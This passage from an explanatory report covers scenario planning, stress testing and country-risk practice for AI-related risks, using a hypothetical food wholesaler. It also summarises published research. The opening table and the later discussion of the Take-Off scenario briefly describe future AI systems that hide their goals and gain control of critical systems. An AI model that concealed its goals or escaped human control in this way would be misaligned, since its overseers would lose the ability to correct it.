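| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | AI slows after 2028, but is substantially more capable than in 2026 | AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and hides its goals | None |
| Hobbs and colleagues, February 2026 | AI stays roughly where it was in late 2025 | AI matches or beats people on most or all abilities | None |
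| Moody's, September 2025 | AI stalls after 2025 | AGI | 40%, 50% and 10% |

The stall in Moody's scenario did not happen. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the longest software task that leading models can finish alone about half the time. According to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science, this rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The measure covers only software tasks, but the hacking ability of Mythos, which Anthropic announced two months later, also points to continued progress. Moody's wrote in December 2025 that AI was continuing to advance rapidly, according to BNamericas' *Geopolitics, cybersecurity, and regulatory divergence raise risks for global AI adoption* (2025).

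Without the stall case, the other two probabilities add up to 60%. Rescaling them gives 83% (50/60) for steady advance and 17% (10/60) for AGI. The AGI figure is probably too low, since rapid progress is stronger evidence for AGI than for steady advance. But neither case covers AI that keeps improving until 2027 and then stops, so some of the probability should go to a scenario that Moody's did not include.

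Moody's may still be right about some of the business effects of its stall case. *AI Could Rewrite Rules of Business and Credit Markets, Moody's Says* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) lists obstacles that slow companies down, such as old IT systems, a shortage of trained staff and unclear regulation. A better model doesn't remove these obstacles by itself, so the effect on an ordinary firm's finances could stay modest for some time.

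Moody's then made a bigger mistake when it assessed how AI would affect different industries. It used only its two most likely scenarios, which left out the one with AGI, and within months one of those two had proved wrong. Britain's risk assessors also excluded scenarios below a likelihood threshold. An organisation that plans only for the most likely scenarios leaves out most catastrophes.

Published sets have other weaknesses. The Government Office for Science left any action by the British government out of its scenarios so that ministers could test policies against each one. A wholesaler using them therefore has to add emergency government action itself. The sets also age quickly. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, the Plateau scenario has AI models that still make mistakes on basic reasoning tasks in 2026. Anyone using a published set should first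 check the date of its evidence, which for Hobbs and colleagues is October 2025.

### One group for the stories, another for the numbers

Scenarios alone aren't enough to judge how much to worry, and Tetlock's experts became worse at judging this after working through them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of underwriters, who assess and price risks for insurers, estimate each story's likelihood and cost. A coordinating body would combine the estimates, publish them with the story and commission another.

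The US government already does half of this for terrorism, by sending insurers an invented attack and asking what they would have to pay. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137 explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the south-west. Nobody has ever set off such a bomb, but the scenario is precise enough for an insurer to look up which buildings downwind it insures.

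The paper sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Each new scenario moves one event from the third group to the second. The expected yearly loss from an event is λ × ξ, where λ is how often it happens per year and ξ is its average cost when it does. An event with a 1 in 100 chance each year and a cost of $100 billion has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. An analyst who doesn't do scenario planning still has some probability π of thinking of the event, so on average they underestimate the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is 0.2, the average underestimate in this example is $0.8 billion a year.

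Carpenter and colleagues separate the people who write the stories from the underwriters who estimate their probability, because a frightening story can inflate the estimate and lead a regulator to ban or delay something useful. Underwriters who had no part in writing a story find it easier to call it nearly impossible. The separation probably also helps the writers, who would be tempted to write only likely stories if they had to defend a probability.

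It may not work as well as the paper suggests. Underwriters read the same vivid details as everyone else, and one extra detail misled the professionals Tversky and Kahneman studied. The paper's mathematical condition for improvement requires underwriters to correct their estimates as a calamity gets more exaggerated, which would itself need to be shown. Nobody can check estimates of events that haven't happened, and the model assumes that the errors average out to zero. It also assumes that people never forget an event once they have imagined it, which wasn't true of the British government.

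The wholesaler can still copy this division of labour in an afternoon. Its operations manager could write a page describing a bad month, and the finance director and the insurance broker, who had no part in writing it, could estimate the cost. A trade association could do this better, because hundreds of members could use one good scenario.

### A set for the wholesaler

Suppose the wholesaler is deciding whether to sign a three-year contract for its AI ordering software and close the desk that takes the other 40% of orders by telephone and email.

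In any future the company should consider, care homes will need food every day and the software will almost certainly run on a model from one of three developers. It is uncertain whether AI will stay cheap and available, whether customers and banks will have money, and whether power and payments will keep working. Eco-Business' *AI access may not always be unlimited as ESG risks mount*, an opinion piece by three consultants, suggests planning for AI that is affordable, expensive or rationed. Any board would do well to ask, as the consultants do, which operations would fail without access to one country's models.

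| Future | What happens | Sign to watch | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap AI | Ordering works well, and restaurants' own AI agents start placing orders | Customers ask to connect their agents | Connect them, but have a person approve unusually large orders |
| Rationed AI | The price doubles, or a government cuts off foreign users | The vendor changes its terms at short notice, or a developer withdraws a model from British customers | Test the second provider that week and put more staff on the order desk |
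| AI bust | AI shares crash, banks lend less and office workers lose their jobs | Customers take five days longer to pay, or the bank asks for extra accounts | Shorten payment terms and postpone buying lorries |
| Bad month | An AI-assisted attack stops card payments and power, or a disease keeps drivers at home | Possibly none | Agree now which customers get food first, and print their addresses and standing orders |

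The company can see these signs for itself. News about more capable models would be a poor choice, because AI keeps improving in the cheap future and may also improve in the bad month. Each sign also needs a named person to check it on a set date. Five extra days of unpaid invoices would tie up £5m, so the finance director should check invoices weekly. Banks and investors use such signs as formal triggers for cutting their exposure to a country.

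Signing a three-year contract and closing the desk is the best choice if AI stays cheap, but it looks much worse if access fails. If the desk is open and no AI orders are recovered, the wholesaler keeps £80,000 of its £200,000 daily margin and loses £70,000 a day after fixed costs. If the desk is closed, every order depends on the AI provider, and the wholesaler loses the full £150,000 of daily fixed costs, less whatever it saved on the desk's wages. In the AI bust, those wages would be a burden. A one-year contract and a smaller desk is not the best plan in any one future, but it is tolerable in all four. If the vendor offers a large discount for three years, the wholesaler can weigh it against the flexibility it would give up.

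### Where the method runs out

Scenario planning relies on fewer of the six assumptions than most practices do. It doesn't require a known frequency, which suits AI risk, or an exact loss, although a stress test can later put a scenario into a financial model. It does assume that the company survives long enough to act, and some actions also depend on an unaffected helper or alternative, such as a second AI provider that is still running.

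The weakest assumption is that the company will get usable warning. Watching for signs helps if a scenario unfolds over weeks, as an AI bust might, but not if an attack begins on a Sunday night. The wholesaler would probably learn of such an attack when its screens went dark. The company should therefore pay for protection against sudden scenarios before any sign appears.

The method also depends on the participants' imagination. Hallett recommended bringing in outsiders to challenge groupthink, and a wholesaler could invite a driver, a care-home manager and somebody from its bank. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends that AI developers use scenario analysis to find risks, alongside techniques that start from a harm and work back to its causes. Scenario writers usually work forwards from the present and can stop whenever the story becomes uncomfortable.

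Scenarios often stop short of catastrophe. In Take-Off, the most alarming of the British government's scenarios, AI systems have hidden goals and significant control over critical systems, which could cause severe harm, but the summary doesn't describe that harm happening. Slow Burn includes a market crash in 2028 that cuts credit and investment, but no British recession follows. A practical reason is that readers ignore scenarios they find unbelievable, as Schoemaker's students seem to have done. But an organisation that borrows these scenarios will have prepared mostly for bad years rather than for catastrophe.

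The wholesaler can correct some of this by extending the scenario until there is nothing more the business could do. In a societal-scale disaster, it might have no banking or card payments but still have food, lorries and a list of care homes, so it is worth deciding in advance who gets the food. If the disaster is unsurvivable, a more detailed scenario would not help, because there is no plan left to test.

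## Stress testing

Stress testing puts figures on a bad scenario to find out whether an organisation would survive it. Banks use it to see how many loan defaults they could absorb, and pension funds to see how far share prices could fall before they ran short of money. The wholesaler's "bad month" has no figures yet, so the board can't tell whether the company would survive it.

### The sum for one bad month

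The tester starts by choosing a severe event. The wholesaler assumes that attackers break into its ordering and stock systems, and that it loses 70% of its orders for 30 days. It loses the 60% that arrive through AI software, plus a quarter of the telephone and email orders, because the staff taking them can't see what is in the cold stores. Thirty days isn't extreme, since Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for 46 days after a cyberattack in 2025, and attackers have better tools now. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury have jointly warned that frontier models can already do more in cyberattacks than a skilled practitioner could, at greater speed and lower cost.

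The next step is to turn the event into shocks, meaning changes to particular numbers in the accounts. A shock can affect prices (shares fall), income (customers stop buying) or operations (machines need replacing). Here the income shock is the missing 70% of orders, and the operational shock is a £3m bill for security specialists, new equipment and overtime.

The finance director then runs the shocks through the company's accounts:

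- Margin still coming in: 30% of £200,000 = £60,000 a day
- Daily loss after fixed costs: £150,000 − £60,000 = £90,000
- Loss over the month: 30 × £90,000 = £2.7m
- Total with the repair bill: £2.7m + £3m = £5.7m
- Money left: £12m − £5.7m = £6.3m

The company should set a pass mark before it sees the result. For a bank, the pass mark is a minimum level of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. The wholesaler might require at least a month's fixed costs, £4.5m, in hand at all times. It passes with £1.8m to spare.

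The last step is to act on the result, and the company may need to act even if it passes. At its normal profit of £50,000 a day, it needs 114 days to earn back £5.7m. If a tenth of its customers never return, profit falls to £30,000 a day and recovery takes 190 days. A second attack of the same kind before then could leave it with less than £1m.

The wholesaler's pass also depends on its bank. If the bank withdrew more than £1.8m of the company's undrawn credit during the attack, the company would fail its own test, and if the bank withdrew more than £6.3m, the company would run out of money. The same would happen if the attackers also locked the invoicing system and the company couldn't collect seven days' worth of sales.

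### Four ways to choose the shock

A historical stress test applies a past crisis to today's accounts. A hypothetical test uses an invented event, as the wholesaler's does. In a system-wide test, many institutions work through one scenario together, so the organisers can see how each one's reaction affects the others. A reverse stress test starts from the organisation's failure and works back to the events that would cause it.

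Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, publishes historical and hypothetical stress tests. At the end of 2025 it held about 21.3 trillion kroner, roughly $2 trillion, most of it in shares. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*, a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis would cost that portfolio 29.8%, the worst result among the 15 past events it lists. A repeat of the 2022 rise in interest rates would cost 19.8%, and a repeat of the first two months of Covid-19 would cost 13.3%.

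Historical tests use shocks that have already happened, so nobody can call them impossible. But they leave out anything that hasn't happened yet, and some cover only part of the past. The fund also calculates its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes, from weekly price movements since January 2007. That period excludes the dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002, probably the nearest precedent for a collapse in AI shares.

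### Norway's AI correction

For its hypothetical tests, the fund picks four scenarios from a longer list. In the one it calls "AI correction", companies' huge spending on AI fails to raise productivity. Investors expect less growth and demand a higher return for the risk of holding shares. People who have lost money spend less, lenders become nervous, and the fall in share prices spreads from AI companies to others. Central banks respond by cutting short-term interest rates, and long-term rates drift down too.

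The fund translates this story into changes in five drivers of prices: dividend growth, the equity risk premium (the extra return investors want for holding shares instead of safe bonds), expected inflation, real interest rates, and the term premium (the extra return for lending over a long period). It uses past episodes and models to estimate the size of each change, then calculates what shares and bonds would be worth and compares that with their current prices.

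A textbook formula shows why modest changes in these drivers can produce an enormous fall:

share price = next year's dividend ÷ (interest rate + risk premium − dividend growth)

Suppose a share will pay a £2 dividend next year, the interest rate is 3%, the risk premium is 3% and dividends are expected to grow by 4% a year. Its price is £2 ÷ (0.03 + 0.03 − 0.04), or £100. If expected growth drops to 3% and the risk premium rises to 4%, the price halves to £50. If the interest rate also falls by a quarter of a point, the price recovers only to about £53. Had the risk premium started at 5%, the share would have been priced at £50, and the same changes in growth and premium would have cut that by a third. Prices fall by more when the risk premium starts low, which is why the fund's managers worry about today's low premiums.

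The results for the end of 2025 were:

| | Value (billion kroner) | Shock | Change (billion kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Property and other real assets | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| Whole fund | 21,286 | −35% | −7,439 |

The AI correction is therefore worse than a repeat of 2008. It is also worse than the version the fund tested a year earlier, because investment in AI has grown and become more concentrated. The fund's harshest scenario, in which the world splits into rival trading blocs, produces a 37% loss, and its managers warn that two scenarios could happen at the same time.

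In the AI correction scenario, bonds gain 10% only because central banks intervene. In the fund's other three scenarios, shares, bonds and real assets all fall at once, as shares and bonds did in 2022. If bonds lost 5% in the AI correction, as they do in the scenario of rival blocs, the fund would lose 39% instead of 35%.

Stress tests have wrongly assumed low interest rates before. In the harshest scenario that the American central bank, the Federal Reserve, set for large banks in 2022, short-term rates stayed near zero. Rates rose steeply instead, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after losing heavily on its bonds. The bank was still exempt from the Federal Reserve's test, but its managers would have learned very little from passing that scenario.

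Norway's test has a gap that matters more for AI catastrophe than for other risks. The fund weighs probability as well as severity when it chooses scenarios, so it leaves out catastrophic events that are very unlikely. This is defensible for an investor, since no mix of shares and bonds protects against the collapse of the whole economy. But it only works if someone knows that the probability is very low, and experts disagree about whether that is true of a catastrophe caused by frontier AI.

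The other gap is that the AI correction scenario covers AI disappointing investors, but not someone using a model to build a weapon or an AI system getting out of control. Its market figures are still useful for those cases. If governments ordered AI models off after a disaster, AI companies would lose their income and their shares could fall at least as far. A pension fund could keep the 53% fall but drop the 10% gain on bonds, since central banks may then be struggling to keep payments running. For every £10m that the wholesaler's pension scheme holds in a similar mix, it should be ready to lose £3.5m to £4m.

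### The Bank of England's AI tests

British work on AI stress tests owes something to pressure from Parliament. The House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance and recommended AI-specific stress tests. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in April. Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) agreed that stress tests were valuable and described three pieces of work. The Bank was working out a range of economic outcomes from AI to make sure its regular tests covered them. It was also adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and simulating markets in which AI agents trade, to learn when they would all sell at once. Breeden did not promise a separate AI test for banks. In March, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026)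 had reported that the Bank would consider adding the results of its scenario planning to its main banking tests, to capture a surge in loan defaults if AI destroyed jobs and businesses.

By July, Bank of England staff had modelled a version of the AI correction in which American shares fall 45% over six quarters and the extra interest that companies pay on their debt rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output ends up 2.2% lower. About half of that loss comes from higher borrowing costs and about 36% from lower share prices. An AI bust would therefore probably reach a company like the wholesaler through its lender and its customers' lenders before it did so through the pension scheme.

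Bank of England staff concluded that British banks would cope, because they had already passed tests with worse recessions. The comparison is fair for this scenario, but it assumes that government bond markets keep working, and the Bank acknowledges that trouble there could have made the consequences more serious. As in the Norwegian scenario, AI companies' profits disappoint and nothing else goes wrong.

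#### Testing many firms at once

A bank that tests itself can assume it will raise cash by selling bonds. But if every bank and pension fund plans to sell the same bonds in the same week, no one will pay the expected price. The Bank of England looks for such clashes in system-wide tests. *System-wide exploratory scenario* records that the Bank launched the first in June 2023. In that exercise, many hedge funds and pension-related funds reported that they would have to close positions if banks cut their short-term lending. Robinson reported in *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook* that the market in sterling corporate bonds could suffer "a jump to illiquidity", meaning that holders suddenly can't sell.

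The current system-wide test covers private markets, where funds lend to companies or buy them outright without using a stock exchange. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) explains that 46 volunteers, including banks, insurers, pension funds and asset managers, received about 200 five-year paths for variables such as interest rates and share prices. Each participant works out its losses and reports what it would do. The Bank then adds up the answers, tells the participants what the others did, and lets them revise their answers. It doesn't use the exercise to judge whether any single firm is solvent. The final report is due in 2027.

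The scenario begins with a geopolitical crisis that disrupts trade, especially in computer hardware. British output falls 4%, inflation peaks at 7% and the Bank's interest rate reaches 7%. Fear that AI will replace existing software lowers the value of software companies, while expensive energy and scarce components slow the development of new models and raise the price of using them. Central banks raise rates in this scenario but cut them in Norway's as technology shares crash, so an organisation that uses only one of the two tests itself against interest rates moving in only one direction.

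The Bank of England publishes its figures by industry, so the wholesaler can use them for free. Companies selling everyday goods such as food lose 10% of their revenue by the second year, and those selling non-essentials lose 20%. Restaurants are in the second group, so the wholesaler should test both figures. If sales fall 10%, its daily margin falls to £180,000 and it still makes £30,000 a day. If sales fall 20%, the margin falls to £160,000, and if wages and rents rise 7% with inflation, its fixed costs rise to £160,500. It would roughly break even in one of the deepest recessions the Bank considers plausible, as long as its lender kept lending to it.

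AI may play a larger part in the Bank of England's next system-wide stress test. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Bloomberg report from October, cites a person familiar with the matter who said turmoil caused by AI was among the options. Two other people said the Bank had not made a decision and had alternatives.

#### When systems fail

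The tests described so far are about money. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* checks whether firms can keep working, or recover, when their systems break. It is voluntary, and the Bank invites all the firms that matter to the financial system as a whole, in rotation. In the 2022 round, participants modelled corrupted data in a retail payment system. The 2026 round involves the failure of a cloud company and other suppliers, and its findings are due in summer 2027.

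In 2022 the participants learned to plan how to limit the harm from a missing payment, for example by giving the customer credit, as well as how to send it another way. This lesson applies well beyond banking. The wholesaler could agree with its suppliers that they will accept payment two weeks late after an attack.

The 2027 round, which includes frontier AI threats, will examine how individual institutions and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services, according to Business Quarter. In the regulators' survey, 88% of responding financial firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The 2027 round will come closer than any of the Bank's earlier tests to covering harm caused by AI, though still harm that banks can recover from. If the Bank follows the 2026 timetable, it won't publish the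 findings until summer 2028, and AI models will have changed a great deal by then.

The Bank of England has outlined three scenarios for how such disruption might look. In the best, defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. In the middle one, large firms protect themselves but a smaller supplier they all share goes down. In the worst, the number of known but unfixed flaws rises sharply and attackers exploit the same ones at many firms at once. In all three, firms have to install fixes much more often. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual rate. A rushed fix can itself cause an outage, so the wholesaler should also test a more ordinary event, in which its vendor installs a faulty fix and the AI ordering service is down for three days. With the order desk still open, that costs £210,000, which the company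 can easily afford.

Regulators ask firms to prepare for events that are "severe but plausible", and the Bank thinks that frontier AI may raise this standard by making fast, large and simultaneous failures more plausible. Firms may not have caught up. KPMG (2026) found that more than nine in ten banking executives thought their bank could withstand a large-scale AI disruption, but around half had tested such a scenario only once and more than a quarter had never done so. KPMG has an interest in selling help with this kind of testing, but the gap between confidence and testing is wide enough to take seriously.

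### The record of stress tests

The best example of stress testing working is from the US in spring 2009, when investors did not trust any bank's accounts. Regulators tested the 19 largest banks against one common scenario and published each bank's results. Ten banks had to raise a total of about $75 billion in new capital. The government promised to provide the money if private investors would not, and confidence began to return.

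European regulators tried something similar in July 2010 with 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of the country's banks. The test had ignored possible losses on government bonds that banks planned to hold until repayment, even though investors feared that governments might not repay. Its designers were officials of those governments, so they could hardly publish a scenario in which one of the governments defaulted.

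In these two tests, how severe the scenario was and whether someone had money to fill the gap seem to have mattered more than the quality of the arithmetic. The 2009 test needed an unharmed rescuer, and the American government was one. A food wholesaler that fails its own test has nobody to give it $75 billion, or even £5m.

Supervisors in the euro area have since become bolder. In 2024 the European Central Bank told 109 banks to assume that all their preventive measures had failed and an attacker had damaged the databases of their core systems. It made 28 of them carry out an actual recovery test. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, contains special studies of AI adoption and of the link between AI and cyber risk, and warns that firms rely heavily on a few outside providers. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's 2025 scenario assumed that share prices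 would fall by half and unemployment would reach 10%. The 22 banks tested would have lost more than $550 billion and still met their minimum capital requirements. Large American banks thus already have to withstand a crash close in scale to the fall in AI shares imagined in Norway or London, although the Federal Reserve's scenario does not mention AI.

### Running the test backwards

All of these tests depend on somebody choosing the right event. A reverse stress test starts with the loss and looks for events that could cause it. In 2026 the European Central Bank asked about 110 banks to find geopolitical events that could cut a key capital ratio by three percentage points. This was a mild version, since most of the banks would survive that loss. Since soon after the financial crisis, British regulators have made banks and insurers look for events that would put them out of business.

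For the wholesaler, failure means running out of money. After the £3m repair bill it has £9m, and with 70% of its orders gone it loses £90,000 a day, so the money lasts:

(£12m − £3m) ÷ £90,000 = 100 days

The same sum works for any share of orders:

| Orders lost | Loss per day | How long £9m lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | No limit |
| 50% | £50,000 | 180 days |
| 70% | £90,000 | 100 days |
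| 100% | £150,000 | 60 days |

The company can lose a quarter of its orders indefinitely, because the remaining margin exactly covers its fixed costs. With no sales, it could last two months. In the recession from the private-markets test, with sales already down 20% and fixed costs up 7%, if an attack removed 70% of the remaining orders, the company would lose £112,500 a day and last 80 days instead of 100.

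The company then has to ask what could cut orders by 70% for 100 days. A failure of the AI provider alone couldn't, because the order desk would keep 40% of orders. With no repair bill either, £12m would last 171 days, which is ample time to find other software or hire more people to answer the telephone. An attack that lasts more than three months is conceivable, but the company would probably be taking orders on paper well before then.

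A collapse in demand is more worrying, because it has already happened. English restaurants closed on the evening of 20 March 2020 and could not reopen their dining rooms until 4 July, 106 days later. If the closure had cost the wholesaler 70% of its orders, with no repair bill and no government help, it would have had about £2.5m left by July. An AI-designed disease could close restaurants for longer. In any of these cases, the wholesaler would be closer to failure if its bank cancelled its credit line, which could happen in an afternoon. The reverse test therefore changes the company's priorities. Its board probably started with the AI software, but that is among the less serious threats on the map, and the terms on which the bank can withdraw credit are worth having a lawyer review.

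A wholesaler can cause a disaster while its accounts still look healthy, for example if a care home gets no food for three days. The company should therefore repeat the reverse test for each service that must not stop, and ask what would prevent a delivery for longer than the customer can wait.

### What the tests take for granted

The six assumptions affect ordinary and reverse tests differently:

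| Assumption | Ordinary stress test | Reverse stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The result shows whether it holds | The test starts by supposing that it doesn't |
| An unharmed helper | Often hidden in the figures, as a bank that keeps lending or a central bank that cuts rates | The tester can remove the helper and see how much sooner failure comes |
| A loss that can be sized | Essential | The organisation's own accounts are enough |
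| A known frequency | Needed for historical measures, and partly for judging what is "plausible" | Not needed |
| Usable warning | Not needed if the money is already set aside | Not needed if the money is already set aside |
| Somewhere unaffected to turn | Assumed in items such as the repair bill | Assumed in the repair bill, but easy to question |

For AI risk the third and fourth rows matter most, because nobody can give either figure and an ordinary test needs at least a guess at the size. If the wholesaler guesses 30 days and the attack lasts 60, passing the test did not show that it could survive. The reverse test's threshold of 100 days is calculated entirely from the company's own accounts, so it is the same whether the cause is a criminal gang, an AI agent that nobody controls or something no scenario writer has thought of. A new AI model can make a long disruption much more likely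 overnight, but the company's money will still last 100 days.

Reverse testing also makes people less likely to leave out events that seem implausible. Someone asked to propose a severe event in a meeting will choose one that colleagues won't laugh at. If the meeting starts by assuming the company is already bankrupt, people have to propose events bad enough to explain the bankruptcy, so extreme suggestions become useful.

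A reverse stress test finds the threshold at which a company fails, but not how much to spend on raising it. A board that learns the company can last 100 days doesn't know whether to pay for 150. The test can also produce an endless list of fatal events, most of which the company can do nothing about, and the list may then be filed without any action. The exercise is worth the time only if it identifies the shortest routes to failure and the company makes a decision about each. An ordinary stress test is better for comparing the cost of two measures against one event, so a company would do well to run both, starting with the reverse test.

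A correlated loss can make the figures in either test wrong. The £3m repair bill is based on security specialists coming when the wholesaler calls. If the same attack has hit 500 companies, the specialists will go to the hospitals and banks first, the 30 days may become 60, and the price will rise. Even if the repair bill stays the same, a 60-day attack costs £8.4m and takes the wholesaler below its £4.5m pass mark. The wholesaler can allow for this in the test by doubling the length of any event that would hit its whole trade.

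Both kinds of test work for a single-organisation loss, and for most sector-wide losses if the tester assumes that some of the helpers are unavailable. In a societal-scale loss, days of money become a doubtful measure. The wholesaler's money would last 100 days only if the bank were open, card payments worked and someone would sell diesel for pounds. With the banks shut, £9m might not pay for one day's deliveries.

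## Country-risk and sovereign-risk practice

A bank that lends abroad can't stop a foreign government from defaulting on its debts, seizing a factory or forbidding companies to send money out of the country. Bankers call the chance of such losses country risk, and the chance that the government itself won't repay is sovereign risk. They control the bank's exposure by deciding in advance how much it will have in each country. The wholesaler's stress test showed roughly how much it could afford to lose. Banks turn a figure like that into a limit, which staff have to respect even while business is going well and they least want one.

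### What a bank does about a country

American supervisors have published the most usable instructions. The *Interagency Statement on Sound Risk-Management Practices*, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in 2002, lists nine elements of country-risk management, from board oversight to audit. One of those two regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, adds much of the detail in *Country Risk Management* (2016), its handbook for bank examiners.

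A bank begins by grading each country. Its analysts look at how much foreign debt falls due soon, how many imports the central bank's reserves would pay for, and whether the courts protect foreign investors. They reassess each country at least once a year and work separately from the staff who earn money by lending there. Usually no borrower gets a better grade than its government. This "sovereign ceiling" exists because a government that runs out of foreign currency can prevent even a healthy company from paying its debts abroad.

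Next the bank adds up what it could lose. Direct exposure is what it has lent or invested in the country. Indirect exposure comes through somebody else, such as a manufacturer at home that can't repay its loan because its foreign customers have stopped paying. Both regulators also count computer services that a bank buys from foreign suppliers, and the OCC includes domestic suppliers that use foreign subcontractors. American banks were supposed to treat foreign technology suppliers as a country risk two decades before access to AI models became a concern.

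The directors then approve a maximum for each country, often as a share of the bank's capital. Supervisors regard exposure to one country as significant once it passes 25% of the bank's core capital plus its allowance for bad loans, and they expect the board to hear about it at least quarterly. For a troubled country, the OCC suggests that 5% or 10% of capital may be significant. Many banks set smaller limits within the total, for example on long loans, because a ten-year loan leaves the bank exposed for much longer than a 90-day loan. They also cap exposure to whole regions, since a crisis in one country can spread to its neighbours, as it did in Asia in 1997.

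A bank's watch list names the countries that need closer attention. The bank decides beforehand what puts a country on the list and what lowers its grade, and a lower grade means a lower limit. If a country has defaulted and shows no sign of recovering, American regulators can require banks to set aside a reserve against their loans there, normally 10% of the loan in the first year and another 15% in each later year.

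The last element is an exit plan. The bank might cut credit lines, buy protection against losses or close its local office. The Federal Reserve wants the procedure written down in advance because it doubts that banks would improvise well in a crisis.

### How well the ratings foresaw losses

All of this depends on how good the grades are. Oetzel, Bettis and Zenner (2001), in *Country risk measures*, tested 11 widely used measures on 17 countries over 19 years and found them very poor at predicting trouble. The study measured trouble by currency movements, so it would miss a government that seizes assets while its currency stays steady.

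Currency crises may simply be hard to predict. Reinhart (2002), in *Default, Currency Crises and Sovereign Credit Ratings*, examined ratings of up to 62 countries and counted a downgrade in the 24 months before a crisis as a warning. The quality of the warnings is then a ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = share of calm periods with a warning ÷ share of crisis periods with a warning

A good indicator scores well below 1. The ratings published by the magazine *Institutional Investor* scored above 1 for both currency and banking crises, so an investor could learn almost nothing from a downgrade about whether one was coming. Agencies usually downgraded a country after its currency had fallen. Ratings predicted defaults considerably better, but this result weakened when Reinhart included the countries that international rescues had saved from almost certain default, such as Mexico and South Korea.

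The best evidence in favour of ratings comes from *Political risk spreads* (Bekaert, Harvey and colleagues, 2014). The paper collected claims that American companies had made since 1984 on their government's political-risk insurer, for things like seized property. In the 20 countries with usable data, political-risk ratings worsened on average for up to four years before the event that led to a claim. Ratings also predicted how much political trouble newspapers would report one, three and five years later. But the paper warns that ratings can't predict what will happen in a particular country, and notes that the Arab Spring seems to have surprised almost everybody.

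Credit ratings for governments run from AAA at the top to D for default, and each step is a notch. BBB– is the lowest "investment grade" rating, and anything below it is "junk". Loussouarn and Vasse (2025), in *Sovereign Credit Ratings in Developing Countries*, counted 51 defaults by rated governments between 1990 and 2023 and calculated how often governments with each rating defaulted within five years:

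| Rating | Fitch | S&P |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0% | 0% |
| AA range | 0% | 0% |
| A range | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| BBB range | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| BB range | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| B range | 13.1% | 16.9% |
| CCC and below | 35.8% | 39.7% |

The order of the ratings is almost exactly right, but Greece was rated A five years before it defaulted in 2012, and S&P rated Cyprus A+ five years before it defaulted in 2013.

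The agencies may also rate some countries more harshly than others. In 2020 the pandemic generally damaged output and public finances more in rich economies, but the agencies downgraded 55% of the rated countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 16% of advanced economies. This isn't proof of bias, because poorer countries have less capacity to absorb a shock. Loussouarn and Vasse think 51 defaults are too few to show whether the ratings are biased.

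A bank that consults all three big rating agencies gets something close to one opinion. Afonso, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign Ratings and Risk Pricing, Agency Divergences in the European Union*, found that the agencies' ratings of EU countries had correlations between 0.954 and 0.971, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Ratings separate riskier countries from safer ones fairly well, but they are poor at predicting when a crisis will happen. They are still useful to a bank that lends to dozens of countries, because it needs to be right only on average, but a similar rating would be much less useful to a wholesaler with one AI provider.

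### Russia in 2022

Russia looked like a sound borrower when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Its government debt was about 20% of GDP and it held nearly $650 billion in reserves, according to BusinessLIVE's *S&P cuts Russia’s rating to junk, Moody’s issues junk warning* (2022). All three big agencies rated it investment grade. S&P cut it to junk within days, and in early March Fitch and Moody's each cut it by six notches at once. Fox Business' *Fitch, Moody's slash Russia's sovereign rating to junk* reports that Fitch knew of only one earlier cut that large, South Korea's in 1997. By the end of March the agencies had withdrawn their Russian ratings because of sanctions.

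The analysts had mostly measured whether Russia could pay its debts. Western governments then froze roughly half of its reserves, and the Russian government restricted payments to foreigners, so Russia's strong balance sheet did little to protect its creditors.

Daily Sabah's *Russia exodus costs foreign firms over $107 billion* (2024) reports a Reuters analysis of company filings that put the cost of leaving Russia at more than $107 billion in write-downs and lost revenue, up by a third from seven months earlier. Free Malaysia Today's *Foreign firms’ losses from exiting Russia top US$107 billion* (2024) reports that Moscow was by then demanding discounts of at least 50% on sales of foreign-owned assets, and that some discounts reached 90%. Exit plans that assumed a sale at market value were therefore of little use.

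Aircraft lessors, which buy planes and rent them to airlines, had even less time. More than 400 of their aircraft, worth around $10 billion, were with Russian airlines at the time of the invasion. EU sanctions gave lessors until 28 March to end the leases, but on 10 March, 14 days after the invasion, Russia banned the export of the planes. AerCap, the largest lessor, had 135 aircraft and 14 engines on lease in Russia and got 22 aircraft and three engines out.

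Their insurers then argued over who should pay. Lessors' policies covered ordinary losses separately from war and government seizure, often with different insurers and a lower maximum payout for the second. AerCap and several other lessors took the dispute to the High Court in London. In June 2025 the judge decided that the Russian government's export ban had caused the loss, so the war-risk insurers had to pay. AerCap won about $1 billion, less than it had sought.

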